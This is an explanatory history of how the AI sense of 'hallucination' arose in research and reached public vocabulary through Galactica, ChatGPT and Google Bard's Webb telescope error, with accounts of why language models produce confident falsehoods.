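# How "hallucination" entered public vocabulary with ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023

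## What "hallucination" meant in AI before November 2022

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is false or unsupported output that a model presents as if it were true, such as a reference to a book that nobody wrote. Definitions differ mainly on what the output must contradict or lack support from. In November 2022, this sense of the word was a researchers' term for a fault of language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next. On 30 November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot that let the public converse with a language model. By December 2023, both the Cambridge Dictionary and Dictionary.com had named "hallucinate" their Word of the Year. The AI sense was among more than 6,000 additions to the Cambridge Dictionary that year.

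Most people already knew the word from psychology and ordinary speech, where to hallucinate is to see or hear something that is not there. Grammarphobia's *Can a chatbot hallucinate?* (2023), an article on a blog about English usage, finds that sense as early as 1646, in the work of the physician Sir Thomas Browne. In an older sense, the verb meant to blunder or be mistaken. It came into English in the mid-1500s from a Latin word for wandering in mind or talking idly. The clergyman John Gaule used it this way in 1652, when he complained of fortune-tellers who had "so often hallucinated" about natural effects. Grammarphobia points out that the AI sense is much closer to this older one, because a chatbot that attributes an invented line to Mark Twain has made an error, not had a vision. However, the computer scientists who first took up the word seem to have had eyesight in mind.

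### How a language model comes to write falsehoods

Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explained text prediction with a toy program that used only the letters h, e, l and o and trained only on the word "hello". The program has to learn that "e" follows "h", "l" follows "he", another "l" follows "hel", and "o" follows "hell". At each step, it scores every letter by how likely it is to come next. The scores are poor at first. In Karpathy's example, after "h", the letter "o" scores 4.1 and the correct letter, "e", scores only 2.2. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers slightly so that "e" scores perhaps 2.3 and the other letters a little less, and repeats this until the predictions fit the text. To write, the program converts its scores into probabilities, picks a letter at random according to them, adds it to the text and predicts again.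 Today's models use fragments of words instead of single letters, and far more text.

This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. A model trained on thousands of biographies will produce a date after "was born on" because a date usually follows those words, whether or not the training text contained the right one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

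It is tempting to blame the word-by-word method for this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the trouble lies deeper, in fitting a model to the statistics of text at all. Their proof turns writing into a yes-or-no problem. Suppose a test consists half of valid statements and half of random errors, and that one uses the model as a judge, accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. The model's rate of error when it writes then has a floor:

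error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudgement) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid answers to a question and E the number of wrong ones. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.5%. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text, and ordinary training keeps it small. Because both terms are small, the floor is roughly twice the rate of misjudgement. A good model rarely misjudges spelling, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so the model has no basis for telling the right date from the others if the birthday is absent from the training text. The floor holds even if the training text contains no errors.

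The paper derives a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts of this kind. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and large models seldom get it wrong. Some errors have other causes, such as how a model processes text. When asked in ten trials how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same DeepSeek model answered either 2 or 3, probably in part because it processes the word as the chunks D, EEP, SEE and K rather than letter by letter. A later DeepSeek model spells the word out before answering and counts correctly.

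None of this makes falsehood inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers also put their models through a second stage of training, partly to reduce false statements, yet the finished chatbots still guess. The paper attributes this to the tests developers use to compare models, which reward guessing. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Nine of the ten well-known tests that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers this way.

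The paper proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the same guess earns 0.2 minus 0.8, or −0.6 points on average, so not answering scores better. This half of the paper analyzes incentives to work out which strategy scores best, but it does not measure how many of any particular model's errors the tests cause.

### Fingerprints and faces

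The complaint that a machine should stay silent when it has no good answer is about as old as the use of "hallucination" in computing. Accounts of that use's origin differ. CBS News reported that Dictionary.com traces one of the first documented uses to a 1971 research paper on teaching computers to read handwriting. Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence "hallucinates"* also traces the word to the 1970s, but to biological models of neurons, where it related to altered perception and dreaming. Neither account quotes a sentence from that decade, so the 1970s origin is best treated as unconfirmed.

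The record is firmer from 1982, when John Tait wrote about automatically summarising English texts. *Why "Hallucination"?* (Pearson, 2024), an essay by a teacher of science fiction and media studies, quotes the early technical reports at some length. Tait described a fault in an earlier program called FRUMP, which would find a story that fitted its expectations, whatever the text actually said. Tait called this "the hallucination of matches" and objected that the program gave no sign of difficulty. Tait thought it would probably have been better for the program to produce no analysis and indicate that it could not process the text.

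Three years later Eric Mjolsness used the word for a useful step in cleaning up smudged fingerprints so that a computer could match them. Mjolsness built a neural network (a program of many simple connected units that learns from examples) that was meant to supply ridges that were not in its input. In the first stage, which Mjolsness named "hallucination", the network turned random input into clean, fingerprint-like patterns. A second stage adjusted the network so that it turned a real but noisy print into a clean one close to the original.

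Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade described a program that turned a small, blurred picture of a face into a larger and sharper one in a 1999 paper, which they presented at a conference the following year. The program filled in the missing detail based on what faces generally look like, and Baker and Kanade wrote that the extra pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated". Every output of such a program is a hallucination in this sense, including the good ones. Computer vision researchers went on using the word approvingly for related tasks, such as filling holes in damaged pictures, according to *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024), a review that collected 333 academic definitions of the term.

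The face paper was so well known that it has often been mistaken for the origin of the term. Ziwei Ji and colleagues state in a footnote to their survey of hallucination in computer-written text that the term first appeared there, but Tait and Mjolsness had both used it earlier. A user copied the footnote into *Hallucination vs Confabulation*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. Tait's complaint about text is also older than any of the image work that Pearson found, which contradicts the account that the term began as praise and later became a criticism. The passages from Tait and Mjolsness do not show that later uses came from earlier ones. Pearson found no citation of Mjolsness in Baker and Kanade, and concludes that computer scientists coined the word more than once.

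### An invented link, and translations of nothing

Karpathy's post of May 2015 is the other popular candidate for the origin, and it is the earliest use here that concerns a language model of the modern kind. Karpathy had trained a small model overnight on 96 megabytes of Wikipedia. It produced well-formatted nonsense, with headings, correctly closed brackets and a reference to a page on Yahoo's website. Karpathy told readers that the address did not exist and that "the model just hallucinated it". The post also applies the word to mathematics, in a caption to some "hallucinated algebraic geometry" from a model trained on a textbook. But when the model produces a false date and identification number, Karpathy writes that it "completely makes up" these things. The post does not define the word or treat the behaviour as a danger, and its tone is delighted. The word may have come from computer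 vision, since Karpathy had earlier experimented with image captions, but the post does not mention a source.

Older machine translation programs tended to fail visibly, in broken sentences. Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles reported in 2017 that the output of newer systems, built on neural networks, was often "quite fluent but entirely unrelated to the input". They did not call this hallucination in that sentence, but Maleki and colleagues class it as such. A 2018 paper by researchers working with Google did use the term, and Pearson quotes its warning that even occasional hallucinations might make users lose trust in a system or give them false confidence in a very wrong translation. This danger is specific to translation, because people who need a translation usually cannot read the original and can judge the result only by its fluency. In the same period, some computer vision researchers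 also began to use the word for an error, in which a program reported objects that were not in the picture.

By then the word had reached at least a few readers outside the research papers. *LLMs and hallucination like white on rice*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, includes its writer's recollection of first seeing the word in an April 2017 entry on Language Log, a group blog about language.

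Research on automatic summaries then made the meaning more exact. A checker can compare a summary with its source document without any outside knowledge. Researchers distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source does not contain. If an article reports that a factory in Leeds will close with the loss of 200 jobs, a summary that gives the figure as 300 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that the factory opened in 1962 contains an extrinsic one, on a strict reading even if the date is correct, because the article does not mention it.

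A chatbot answering a general question has no such document to work from, so the definitions had to change. Kalai and colleagues take the distinction between "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations from a 2020 paper by Joshua Maynez and colleagues, among others. They apply "intrinsic" to output that contradicts the user's prompt, as in the miscounted Ds, and "extrinsic" to output that contradicts the training data or external reality. Under these definitions, a true addition is no longer a hallucination. The word's meaning had shifted from unfaithfulness to a text towards plain falsehood, and it reached the public in this looser sense.

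### BlenderBot 2

Chatbot researchers were using the word in its looser sense by 2021. Mullins (2023), in *Cambridge Dictionary names 'Hallucinate' Word of the Year 2023*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, quotes an April 2021 abstract criticizing the best conversational models for "factual incorrectness and hallucination of knowledge". The phrase still lists the two separately, which suggests they might be different things.

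*Blender Bot 2.0* (2021), a blog post published on 16 July by Facebook AI, introduced a chatbot that could search the internet and keep a long-term memory of its conversations. Its harshest criticism was of earlier models, though later retellings describe it as a warning that BlenderBot 2 was prone to hallucinate. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, wrote that the first BlenderBot and OpenAI's GPT-3 "infamously hallucinate knowledge", meaning that they confidently state incorrect information. The company wrote that it had reduced hallucinations in the new chatbot but that "some remain", and that a system which hallucinates something damaging or deceptive can cause real-world harm.

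The post reported an improvement from 9.1% to 3.0%. ParlAI's *BlenderBot 2.0*, the research page for the same release, lists both figures under "Factually Incorrect (%)", based on human evaluators' judgements. The company had therefore measured incorrectness, and called it "hallucinations" when addressing a broader audience. The 3.0% rate came from a setting in which the chatbot searched the internet for its replies. When the same model switched between searching the internet, consulting its memory and doing neither, the rate was 6.0%.

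Journalists who covered the release adopted its vocabulary. Engadget's *Facebook's BlenderBot chat AI no longer has the mental capacity of a goldfish* said that the first BlenderBot had "a strong tendency to hallucinate knowledge", and likened this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. It neither defined the word nor presented it as new. However, Engadget is a technology site and its wording follows Facebook's closely, so the article is weak evidence that the word was in general use. In scholarship, the word had hardly spread beyond computer science, and Maleki and colleagues found almost no definitions from other fields before the launch of ChatGPT. As late as May 2023, Grammarphobia reported that no standard dictionary had yet recognised the chatbot sense.

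## Galactica and ChatGPT, November 2022 to January 2023

On 15 November 2022, sixteen months after its post about BlenderBot 2, Meta opened a public web demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists. Every answer carried a warning that such models "are prone to hallucinate text". Meta closed the demo on 17 November, after scientists complained that it was inventing research. On 30 November OpenAI opened ChatGPT, which also invented research. OpenAI's announcement did not use the word "hallucination". Halpern (2023), in *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet*, puts ChatGPT's audience at a million users within five days and a hundred million a month within two months.

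### A language model for science

Galactica came in five sizes, ranging from 125 million to 120 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (*Galactica*, 2022) trained it on 48 million papers, plus textbooks, encyclopedias, computer code, chemical formulas and protein sequences. Other developers mostly used unfiltered web text, and the team wanted to know whether a smaller, carefully chosen collection would produce a better model.

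Meta made large promises about Galactica. The paper's abstract describes a model that "can store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge", and the team hoped such models would replace search engines as the way people access the scientific literature. According to the launch message on Twitter, Galactica could summarize research, solve mathematical problems and generate "Wiki articles". Taylor and colleagues even used it to help write their paper, including by having it recommend missing citations.

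Galactica generated those citations rather than looking them up as a search engine would. In the training text, the team put a special marker before and after every reference, so the model learned where references belong and what they look like. When it reached such a place in its own output, Galactica wrote a title and an author's name piece by piece, as it wrote everything else. It could therefore invent a paper, while a search program picks one from an index and can at worst pick the wrong one. Yet in a test of 1,869 places in real papers where a reference belonged, the largest version of Galactica supplied the correct one 36.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best of three search programs and 7.1% for the smallest version of Galactica. Real but wrong papers and invented ones both counted as errors.

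The team had also tried identifying papers by alphanumeric codes. Titles gave more correct references, but Taylor and colleagues found them "more prone to hallucination error at lower scales", meaning in smaller versions of the model. Elsewhere in the paper, they use "hallucination" for a model's tendency to "blend information together", which describes how an error arises more than what is wrong with it.

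They tested truthfulness more directly with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects. The largest Galactica chose the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT, an older and larger general-purpose model from Meta. The three smallest versions scored 19%. Taylor and colleagues called these results low and concluded that poor training text could not fully explain why language models do badly on the test. In the paper's closing pages, they called for some way of assuring that a model's output is "correct and factual" before anyone builds products on it, but the demo went online without any such check.

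### Two days online

Michael Black, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, asked Galactica about subjects he knew well. When he asked about making 3D figures of clothed people from a picture or video, Galactica invented a paper, attributed it to Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta, and linked to code that did not exist either, according to AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science*. It attributed another invented paper to Thiemo Alldieck, a real researcher at Google. Black found that every answer was wrong or biased but sounded authoritative.

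Other people asked for encyclopedia entries. In *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality*, an article in a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write for one another, JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues (2022) mention an entry about Soviet bears in space that came with false citations. They requested an entry on the newspaper itself and got fluent prose with the false information that it had begun in print. Tristan Greene, a writer for the technology site The Next Web, got research papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass, which Galactica recommended as a source of "dietary silicon".

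After the demo closed, the blog AI Weirdness tried one of the smaller versions, which Meta had left available for download. When asked how many giraffes had flown on a lunar mission, the model answered 28, with 15 on the Moon and 13 on Mars. In the next sentence, it divided the same 28 into 17 and 11. Galactica's defenders considered such leading questions a misuse. The blog replied that researchers have to tell a search tool what they are looking for, and that a tool that finds it "whether or not it exists" doesn't help them.

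Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said that Galactica's fluent errors were "entirely predictable", because a language model has access only to the distribution of words in its training text. Grady Booch, a software engineer, called Galactica "little more than statistical nonsense at scale". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, defended it. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), he compared it to a car's driving assistant, a convenience that does not replace the driver's own thinking. He also told Greene that journalists and academics have a duty to avoid being fooled.

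This defence works best for users, who have seen the warning. Black thought a warning about hallucinations was not enough because he was worried about everyone else. Once someone pastes an invented reference into a manuscript, it no longer carries the warning, and later authors may copy it. Pumarola and Alldieck would then collect citations for papers they had never written.

Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November, Vice reported, and described it as "paused". "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it," LeCun wrote on Twitter. "Happy?" Most accounts say that Galactica was online for three days, although its launch and removal dates are about two days apart.

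A year later, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that Galactica had been a research project and never a product, and that the gap between what people expected and what the research could deliver "was too big". Meta had closed the demo so that it would not mislead people into relying on it. Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, was more critical of the team. In remarks that the software developer Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog, Taylor recalled that eight overstretched people had released a "base model without checks", trusting that four disclaimers about hallucinations would be enough. They had wanted to learn what scientists would ask, but Taylor complained that journalists had "queried it outside its domain", though he added that the team should have known better. His complaint fits the giraffe and crushed glass examples, but not Black or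 the academics writing for The Conversation, who asked Galactica about technical concepts from their own fields and found that it used the right terms but got the details wrong.

### ChatGPT's launch post

OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a "research preview" that would help the company learn about ChatGPT's strengths and weaknesses. The first limitation it listed was that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". OpenAI gave three reasons why this is hard to fix, all of which come from how it trained the chatbot.

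That training started from an existing language model. People first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the chatbot, and the model learned to imitate these conversations. Trainers then ranked several answers to the same message from best to worst. A second program learned from these rankings to predict which answers people would prefer, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so that its answers scored higher with that program.

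One difficulty was that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". The score reflected what trainers liked, and the procedure never compared an answer with the facts. Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened. One answer gives 1931 with convincing detail, and the other admits uncertainty. A trainer who does not look up the date may well prefer the first, and training then moves the chatbot towards similar answers whether or not 1931 is right. Further down the list, OpenAI acknowledged a related bias among trainers, who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

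The second reason is that training the chatbot to decline more questions would also make it decline some that it can answer correctly. If it answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, a more cautious version might withhold 15 of the wrong answers and 25 of the right ones. The share of its answers that are correct would rise from 80% to about 92%, but it would answer only 60 questions. To withhold only the wrong answers, it would need a reliable signal of when it is wrong. ChatGPT evidently lacked one, because OpenAI reported that it could claim not to know an answer and then give it correctly after a slight rewording of the question.

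The third problem lies in the sample conversations. OpenAI wrote that the right response depends on "what the model knows", but the person writing the sample can only go by their own knowledge. If a trainer knows the birthday of an obscure chemist and writes it down, a model whose earlier training text did not contain that date learns mainly to answer such questions with a date, even if it has to guess. Conversely, a trainer who writes "I don't know" in reply to a question the model could have answered teaches it to hold back.

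OpenAI showed the effect of the training by asking ChatGPT and an earlier model, InstructGPT, about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT replied that Columbus had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506 and offered to imagine the visit anyway. The post lists the ability to "challenge incorrect premises" among the chatbot's features.

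### The cycloidal inverted electromagnon

Teresa Kubacka, a data scientist in Zurich with a doctorate in physics, tried a false premise that was harder to spot. She made up a physical phenomenon, the "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", and asked ChatGPT about it to see whether it could tell real things from invented ones. Because she had invented the phenomenon, any answer that described it as real had to be false, and nobody needed to judge the details.

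According to NPR's *A new AI chatbot might do your homework for you*, ChatGPT gave a specific, plausible explanation with citations, convincing enough that Kubacka checked whether the phenomenon might be real after all. The citations settled the question, because they named well-known physicists but the publications did not exist. Kubacka told NPR that untrustworthy references erode trust in "citing science whatsoever".

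ChatGPT probably did better on the Columbus example because the subject is more familiar. Many texts give the year of Columbus's death, but nobody had written that Kubacka's phenomenon does not exist, because Kubacka had only just invented it. Its name also consists of words that physicists use. ChatGPT could do better on a well-documented subject. When a contributor to The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), a blog about academic publishing, asked whether childhood vaccination causes autism, ChatGPT answered that there is no scientific evidence for this, and the contributor was satisfied. Kubacka's test is a single case and gives no error rate, but it shows that two weeks after Galactica's withdrawal the public had access to another system with the same fault that had alarmed Black, including putting real experts' names on imaginary papers.

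### Why Meta withdrew one and the other spread

The two systems' different fates are therefore hard to explain by how much false information each produced. Pineau said Galactica hallucinated less than other models because it was trained on scientific text. The TruthfulQA scores give her claim some support, but they compare Galactica with older models, not with ChatGPT.

The companies' promises matter more. AI Weirdness argued that all large language models had Galactica's flaws, and that the problem was Meta's description of it as a model that worked. An invented paper from Galactica contradicted Meta's announcement, whereas OpenAI's announcement had acknowledged that ChatGPT could make such errors. Users who found one in ChatGPT could enter it in a feedback contest for up to $500 in credits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said publicly that it would be a mistake to rely on ChatGPT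 for anything important. However, Galactica carried a blunter warning than ChatGPT, which OpenAI warned "may occasionally generate incorrect or misleading information", and Kubacka's exchange contradicted OpenAI's claim about incorrect premises.

The two systems also had different audiences. Galactica's first users were scientists, who could check a reference in their own field within minutes. People used ChatGPT for homework, computer code and comic scenes as well, and an invented reference does no harm in a comic scene. The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2022), in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, attributed part of the anger to distrust of Meta, and supposed that a lesser-known or more trusted company would have had more leeway. But academics soon raised much the same objections to ChatGPT, which stayed online, so their criticism alone cannot have been enough to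 close a demo.

The conversational format probably helped ChatGPT. Users could question an answer or ask for another, whereas Galactica produced what looked like finished papers and encyclopedia entries, which people are used to trusting. But a conversational format did not guarantee success. Meta had released a newer version of its BlenderBot chatbot in August 2022, and that November Vice recalled its "offensive and untrue" statements. The New York Times judged Google's chatbot LaMDA better at free-flowing conversation than ChatGPT, but Google let only a limited number of outsiders use it.

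Taylor's phrase "base model without checks" reflects a real difference in how Galactica and ChatGPT were trained. Galactica's team had mixed examples of tasks into the training text but left out a second stage of training on instructions, which they recommended in their paper as follow-up work. OpenAI had used people's rankings to shape what ChatGPT would say and refuse, and had added a separate filter for unsafe content. These measures probably did more to reduce offensive output than invented references. Offensive output was a large part of Galactica's trouble, since Greene had also obtained antisemitic and homophobic papers from it. The missing second stage and Meta's promises together seem the best explanation for how quickly Galactica was withdrawn, though nobody tested this by releasing it as a better-trained chatbot with more modest claims.

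### From "nonsense" to "hallucination"

Galactica had shown every user the word "hallucination", but most of the coverage used other words. Will Douglas Heaven's article for MIT Technology Review, *Why Meta's latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022), described the tendency to "assert falsehoods as facts". Its subheading said that Galactica had "mindlessly spat out biased and incorrect nonsense". JPxG and colleagues repeated that phrase, as did a post on a statistics blog, *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022). Vice wrote "fake and misleading", and The Conversation wrote "authoritative-sounding scientific nonsense". Al-Sibai's *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers* used "fake" in its headline and opened with "Fabulating". *A Few Words About Bullshit*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus,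 also used "prevaricates" and "confabulate".

Greene was an exception. He wrote that language models "hallucinate, lie, omit" and referred to "the hallucination problem" without explaining the term, presumably because he expected readers of a technology site to know it. AI Business used the word only when quoting Galactica's warning, and The Decoder used it when reporting Black's objection to that warning. A year later, VentureBeat described the episode in hindsight as an outcry over hallucinations, but at the time people were mostly complaining about fake papers. VentureBeat itself noted that the word "had not yet made it into the mainstream".

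General news organizations began to explain the term after ChatGPT launched. *The New Chatbots Could Change the World. Can You Trust Them?* (Metz, 2022) did so in the New York Times on 10 December, ten days after the launch, though it may not have been the first. Metz's example came from LaMDA, which had described a meeting between Mark Twain and the jeans maker Levi Strauss and said that Twain had worked for him. The two men lived in San Francisco at the same time but never worked together. "Scientists call that problem 'hallucination,'" Metz wrote, adding that chatbots, "much like a good storyteller", reshape what they have learned "with no regard for whether it is true". He had talked for months with the scientists who build chatbots, so he may well have picked up the word from them. The print headline, "Chat Bots Can Amaze, But Also Lie", used the more familiar word "lie".

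NPR, the American public radio network, introduced the term in almost the same way that month. After describing Kubacka's invented sources, NPR wrote, "Scientists call these fake generations 'hallucinations.'" It also quoted Ethan Mollick, a business professor, who compared ChatGPT to an eager intern "who sometimes lies to you". Both news organizations put the term in quotation marks and attributed it to scientists, as writers do with jargon they don't expect readers to know. Some users explained the term to each other in a similar way. In *ChatGPT produces made-up nonexistent references*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one participant wrote, "This is called 'hallucination'".

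By 24 January 2023, Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* was using the term without mentioning scientists. It wrote that ChatGPT "'hallucinates' — that is, makes stuff up", and cited one expert's estimate that this happened 15% to 20% of the time. Axios did not name the expert or say what counted as a hallucination, so the figure is of little use as a measurement. Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous* defined hallucination more carefully, as saying things that "sound plausible and authoritative but simply aren't so".

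Plainer descriptions remained common that January. A guest on the Boston radio station WBUR (2023) said language models "can't tell truth from falsity". In *ChatGPT Cites Economics Papers That Do Not Exist*, a post on an economics blog, the graduate student Will Hickman and a co-author (2023) warned against using the chatbot for literature reviews because it mixed correct references with false ones. The work was later published as a paper whose title began "ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations".

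## Google Bard's telescope error and the spread of the word, February to July 2023

On Monday 6 February 2023, Google announced its chatbot, Bard, with an advertisement that contained a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope. By the close of trading that Wednesday, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had lost about $100 billion in market value. Most reporters called the false statement an error, a mistake or a wrong answer. The head of Google Search used the word "hallucination" in a newspaper interview that Saturday.

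### Three days in February

In the blog post *An important next step on our AI journey*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Bard would go to "trusted testers" first and to the public within weeks. He promised "fresh, high-quality responses" that drew on the web. One of his examples was using Bard to explain the Webb telescope's discoveries to a nine-year-old.

The same day, Google posted a short animation on Twitter in which a user asks Bard about discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope, and Bard offers three. Two of them, about "green pea" galaxies and galaxies 13 billion years old, were correct, according to Howell (2023), in *James Webb Telescope question costs Google $100 billion*. The third, that Webb "took the very first pictures" of a planet beyond our solar system, was wrong. The Very Large Telescope, a ground-based observatory in Chile, had photographed a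 planet called 2M1207b in 2004, and Webb didn't launch until December 2021.

Astronomers were the first to notice Bard's error. Neowin's *Google's Bard chatbot AI gets its facts wrong* reproduces a correction that the astrophysicist Grant Tremblay tweeted on Tuesday 7 February, citing the 2004 research. That same day, Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine, built on OpenAI's technology.

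Reuters reported the error on Wednesday, hours before Google presented Bard at an event in Paris. Coulter (2023), in *Google AI chatbot Bard offers inaccurate information in company ad*, noted that Google had not yet responded. A Google spokesperson later said the error showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process". The rest of the reply repeated, almost word for word, a sentence from Monday's announcement about making sure Bard's answers met a high bar for "groundedness in real-world information". ACS, the Australian Computer Society's news site, found the advertisement still online after 1.3 million views.

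### What the shares did

Reports of the fall in Alphabet's shares range from 7% to 9%, mainly because they describe different moments. Reuters reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023) that the shares were down as much as 9% during the day. They closed 7.7% lower, according to Inquirer Business' *Wall St falls after recent strong gains, Alphabet shares sink* (2023), and MarketBeat, a site for investors, gives the closing price as $99.37. Olson (2023), in *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*, wrongly told NPR's audience that the loss had balanced out by the close. The mistake may have come from Reuters' description of the shares as "roughly flat" in after-hours trading.

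The $100 billion figure is about right. *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) valued the company at $1.27 trillion that afternoon, with the shares at about $99. A 7.7% fall to that level is a loss of roughly $106 billion.

It is unclear how much of the fall in Alphabet's shares was caused by Bard's wrong answer. Google's presentation in Paris gave no details of how or when Bard would become part of its search engine, and Microsoft had shown a working product the day before. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that Google seemed to have "fallen asleep" on bringing AI to search, and he blamed the wrong answer on the rush to catch up. In the South China Morning Post's version of the Reuters story, *Google's ChatGPT rival Bard gives wrong answer in ad, sending shares diving*, Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities called the sell-off "ChatGPT driven". The whole market also fell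 that day, as US central bank officials signalled further interest rate rises. The Nasdaq index lost 1.68%, partly because of Alphabet's own fall.

The timing does not show how much of the fall in Alphabet's shares the error caused. Tremblay's correction was already public on Tuesday, when the shares reached $108.18. They fell on Wednesday, but the Reuters report and the Paris event came within hours of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. The shares fell again on Thursday, to $95.01, though by then the error was widely known. Investors who already feared that Google was falling behind probably saw the wrong answer as a symptom, and headlines that attributed the whole $100 billion loss to one sentence overstate its effect.

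### "Error", not "hallucination"

Coulter's first report for Reuters used "inaccurate" and "error", and the agency's fuller story that day added "flubs". Neither contains the word "hallucination". *Incident 467* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, collects 14 news reports connected with the episode, and none of their headlines uses the word either. The headlines use "mistake", "wrong answer", "bad answer" and "factual error". Gizmodo's *Google Bungles AI Reveal With Incorrect Webb Telescope Facts* was harsher, saying the chatbot "told a lie". Even NPR, which had explained "hallucinations" to its audience in December, called this a factual error.

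The word did appear in the body of some articles. The Verge's *Google's AI chatbot Bard makes factual error in first demo* (2023) said that such systems "frequently 'hallucinate' — that is, make up information". ACS also used it, misspelt and in quotation marks, but about ChatGPT. Both were writing for people interested in technology and used the word for a general tendency of chatbots. "Error" was enough to describe Bard's sentence about the telescope, since anyone could look up the right answer.

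### Whether Bard hallucinated

Bard's sentence was a hallucination under the broad definition, which covers any falsehood presented as fact. But unlike the papers that Galactica and ChatGPT invented, it was very close to a true statement.

On 1 September 2022, NASA (2022) published *NASA's Webb Takes Its First-Ever Direct Image of Distant World*. The post begins "For the first time" and reports that astronomers had used Webb to directly photograph an exoplanet, a planet outside the solar system. "First" here means the first by Webb, while in Bard's sentence it means the first by anyone. The wording is otherwise so similar that a hurried reader could easily turn NASA's claim into Bard's. Kelvey's (2022) headline in the Independent, "Nasa reveals first ever image of planet outside our solar system taken by Webb ...", was even closer to Bard's wording and would be false without its last four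 words.

In the PCMag article *No, That's Wrong*, Kan (2023) suggested that this was how Bard made the mistake. He also cited the astronomer Bruce Macintosh, who thought that NASA's "ambiguous" press releases might have confused the program. Macintosh was well placed to judge, having photographed an exoplanet 14 years before Webb's launch and worked on Webb's picture (UC Santa Cruz, 2022).

Payload's *BardAI Incorrectly Answers JWST Question* mistakenly attributed Bard's error to phrasing, arguing that Webb had taken the first images of one particular planet, HIP 65426 b. According to NASA's post, astronomers discovered that planet in 2017 with the Very Large Telescope, which also took images of it, and the Hubble telescope had photographed exoplanets from space before Webb did. The picture was only Webb's own first image of an exoplanet.

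The garbling theory fits the way language models work, since a model that has learned which words go together can easily lose the word that limits a claim. It remains a guess, because nobody has shown which text, if any, Bard drew on. Researchers would call Bard's sentence a hallucination in either case. If Bard was working from NASA's post, the sentence contradicted its source, which researchers on automatic summaries would call an intrinsic hallucination. If Bard was relying on its training alone, the sentence was false about the world, which Kalai and colleagues would count as an extrinsic one.

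Some people would still not call Bard's error a hallucination. In a later post, Willison agreed with a complaint that the word had become "nearly worthless" because people applied it to any mistake a model makes, when it had first described things made up "out of whole cloth". Bard's sentence was not made up in that way. However, Facebook was already using "hallucinate" for confident incorrect statements in 2021, so the word was not limited to outright invention even then.

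People also garble true statements. That April, Fortune (2023) wrongly reported that Bard had credited Webb with photographing an exoplanet in 2005, sixteen years before the telescope's launch. The year probably came from the confirmation of 2M1207b as a planet, which Bove had correctly dated to 2005 in an earlier Fortune article.

### "Something we call hallucination"

On 11 February, the German newspaper Welt am Sonntag published an interview with Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of Google Search, who had presented Bard in Paris. Arab News' *Google cautions against 'hallucinating' chatbots* (2023) reported it in English. Raghavan said this kind of AI "can sometimes lead to something we call hallucination", in which a machine gives "a convincing but completely made-up answer". He added that minimizing this was one of the fundamental tasks.

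Raghavan was speaking to the general public, so he introduced "hallucination" with "something we call", which marks it as insiders' vocabulary, and explained it immediately. The English wording is a translation from the published German, so little can be concluded from his exact words. Prakash (2023), in *Tech leaders from Google search boss Prabhakar Raghavan*, has "fictitious" where Arab News has "made-up". None of the quoted remarks applies the word "hallucination" to the telescope error. Prakash made that connection, commenting that Raghavan "would know".

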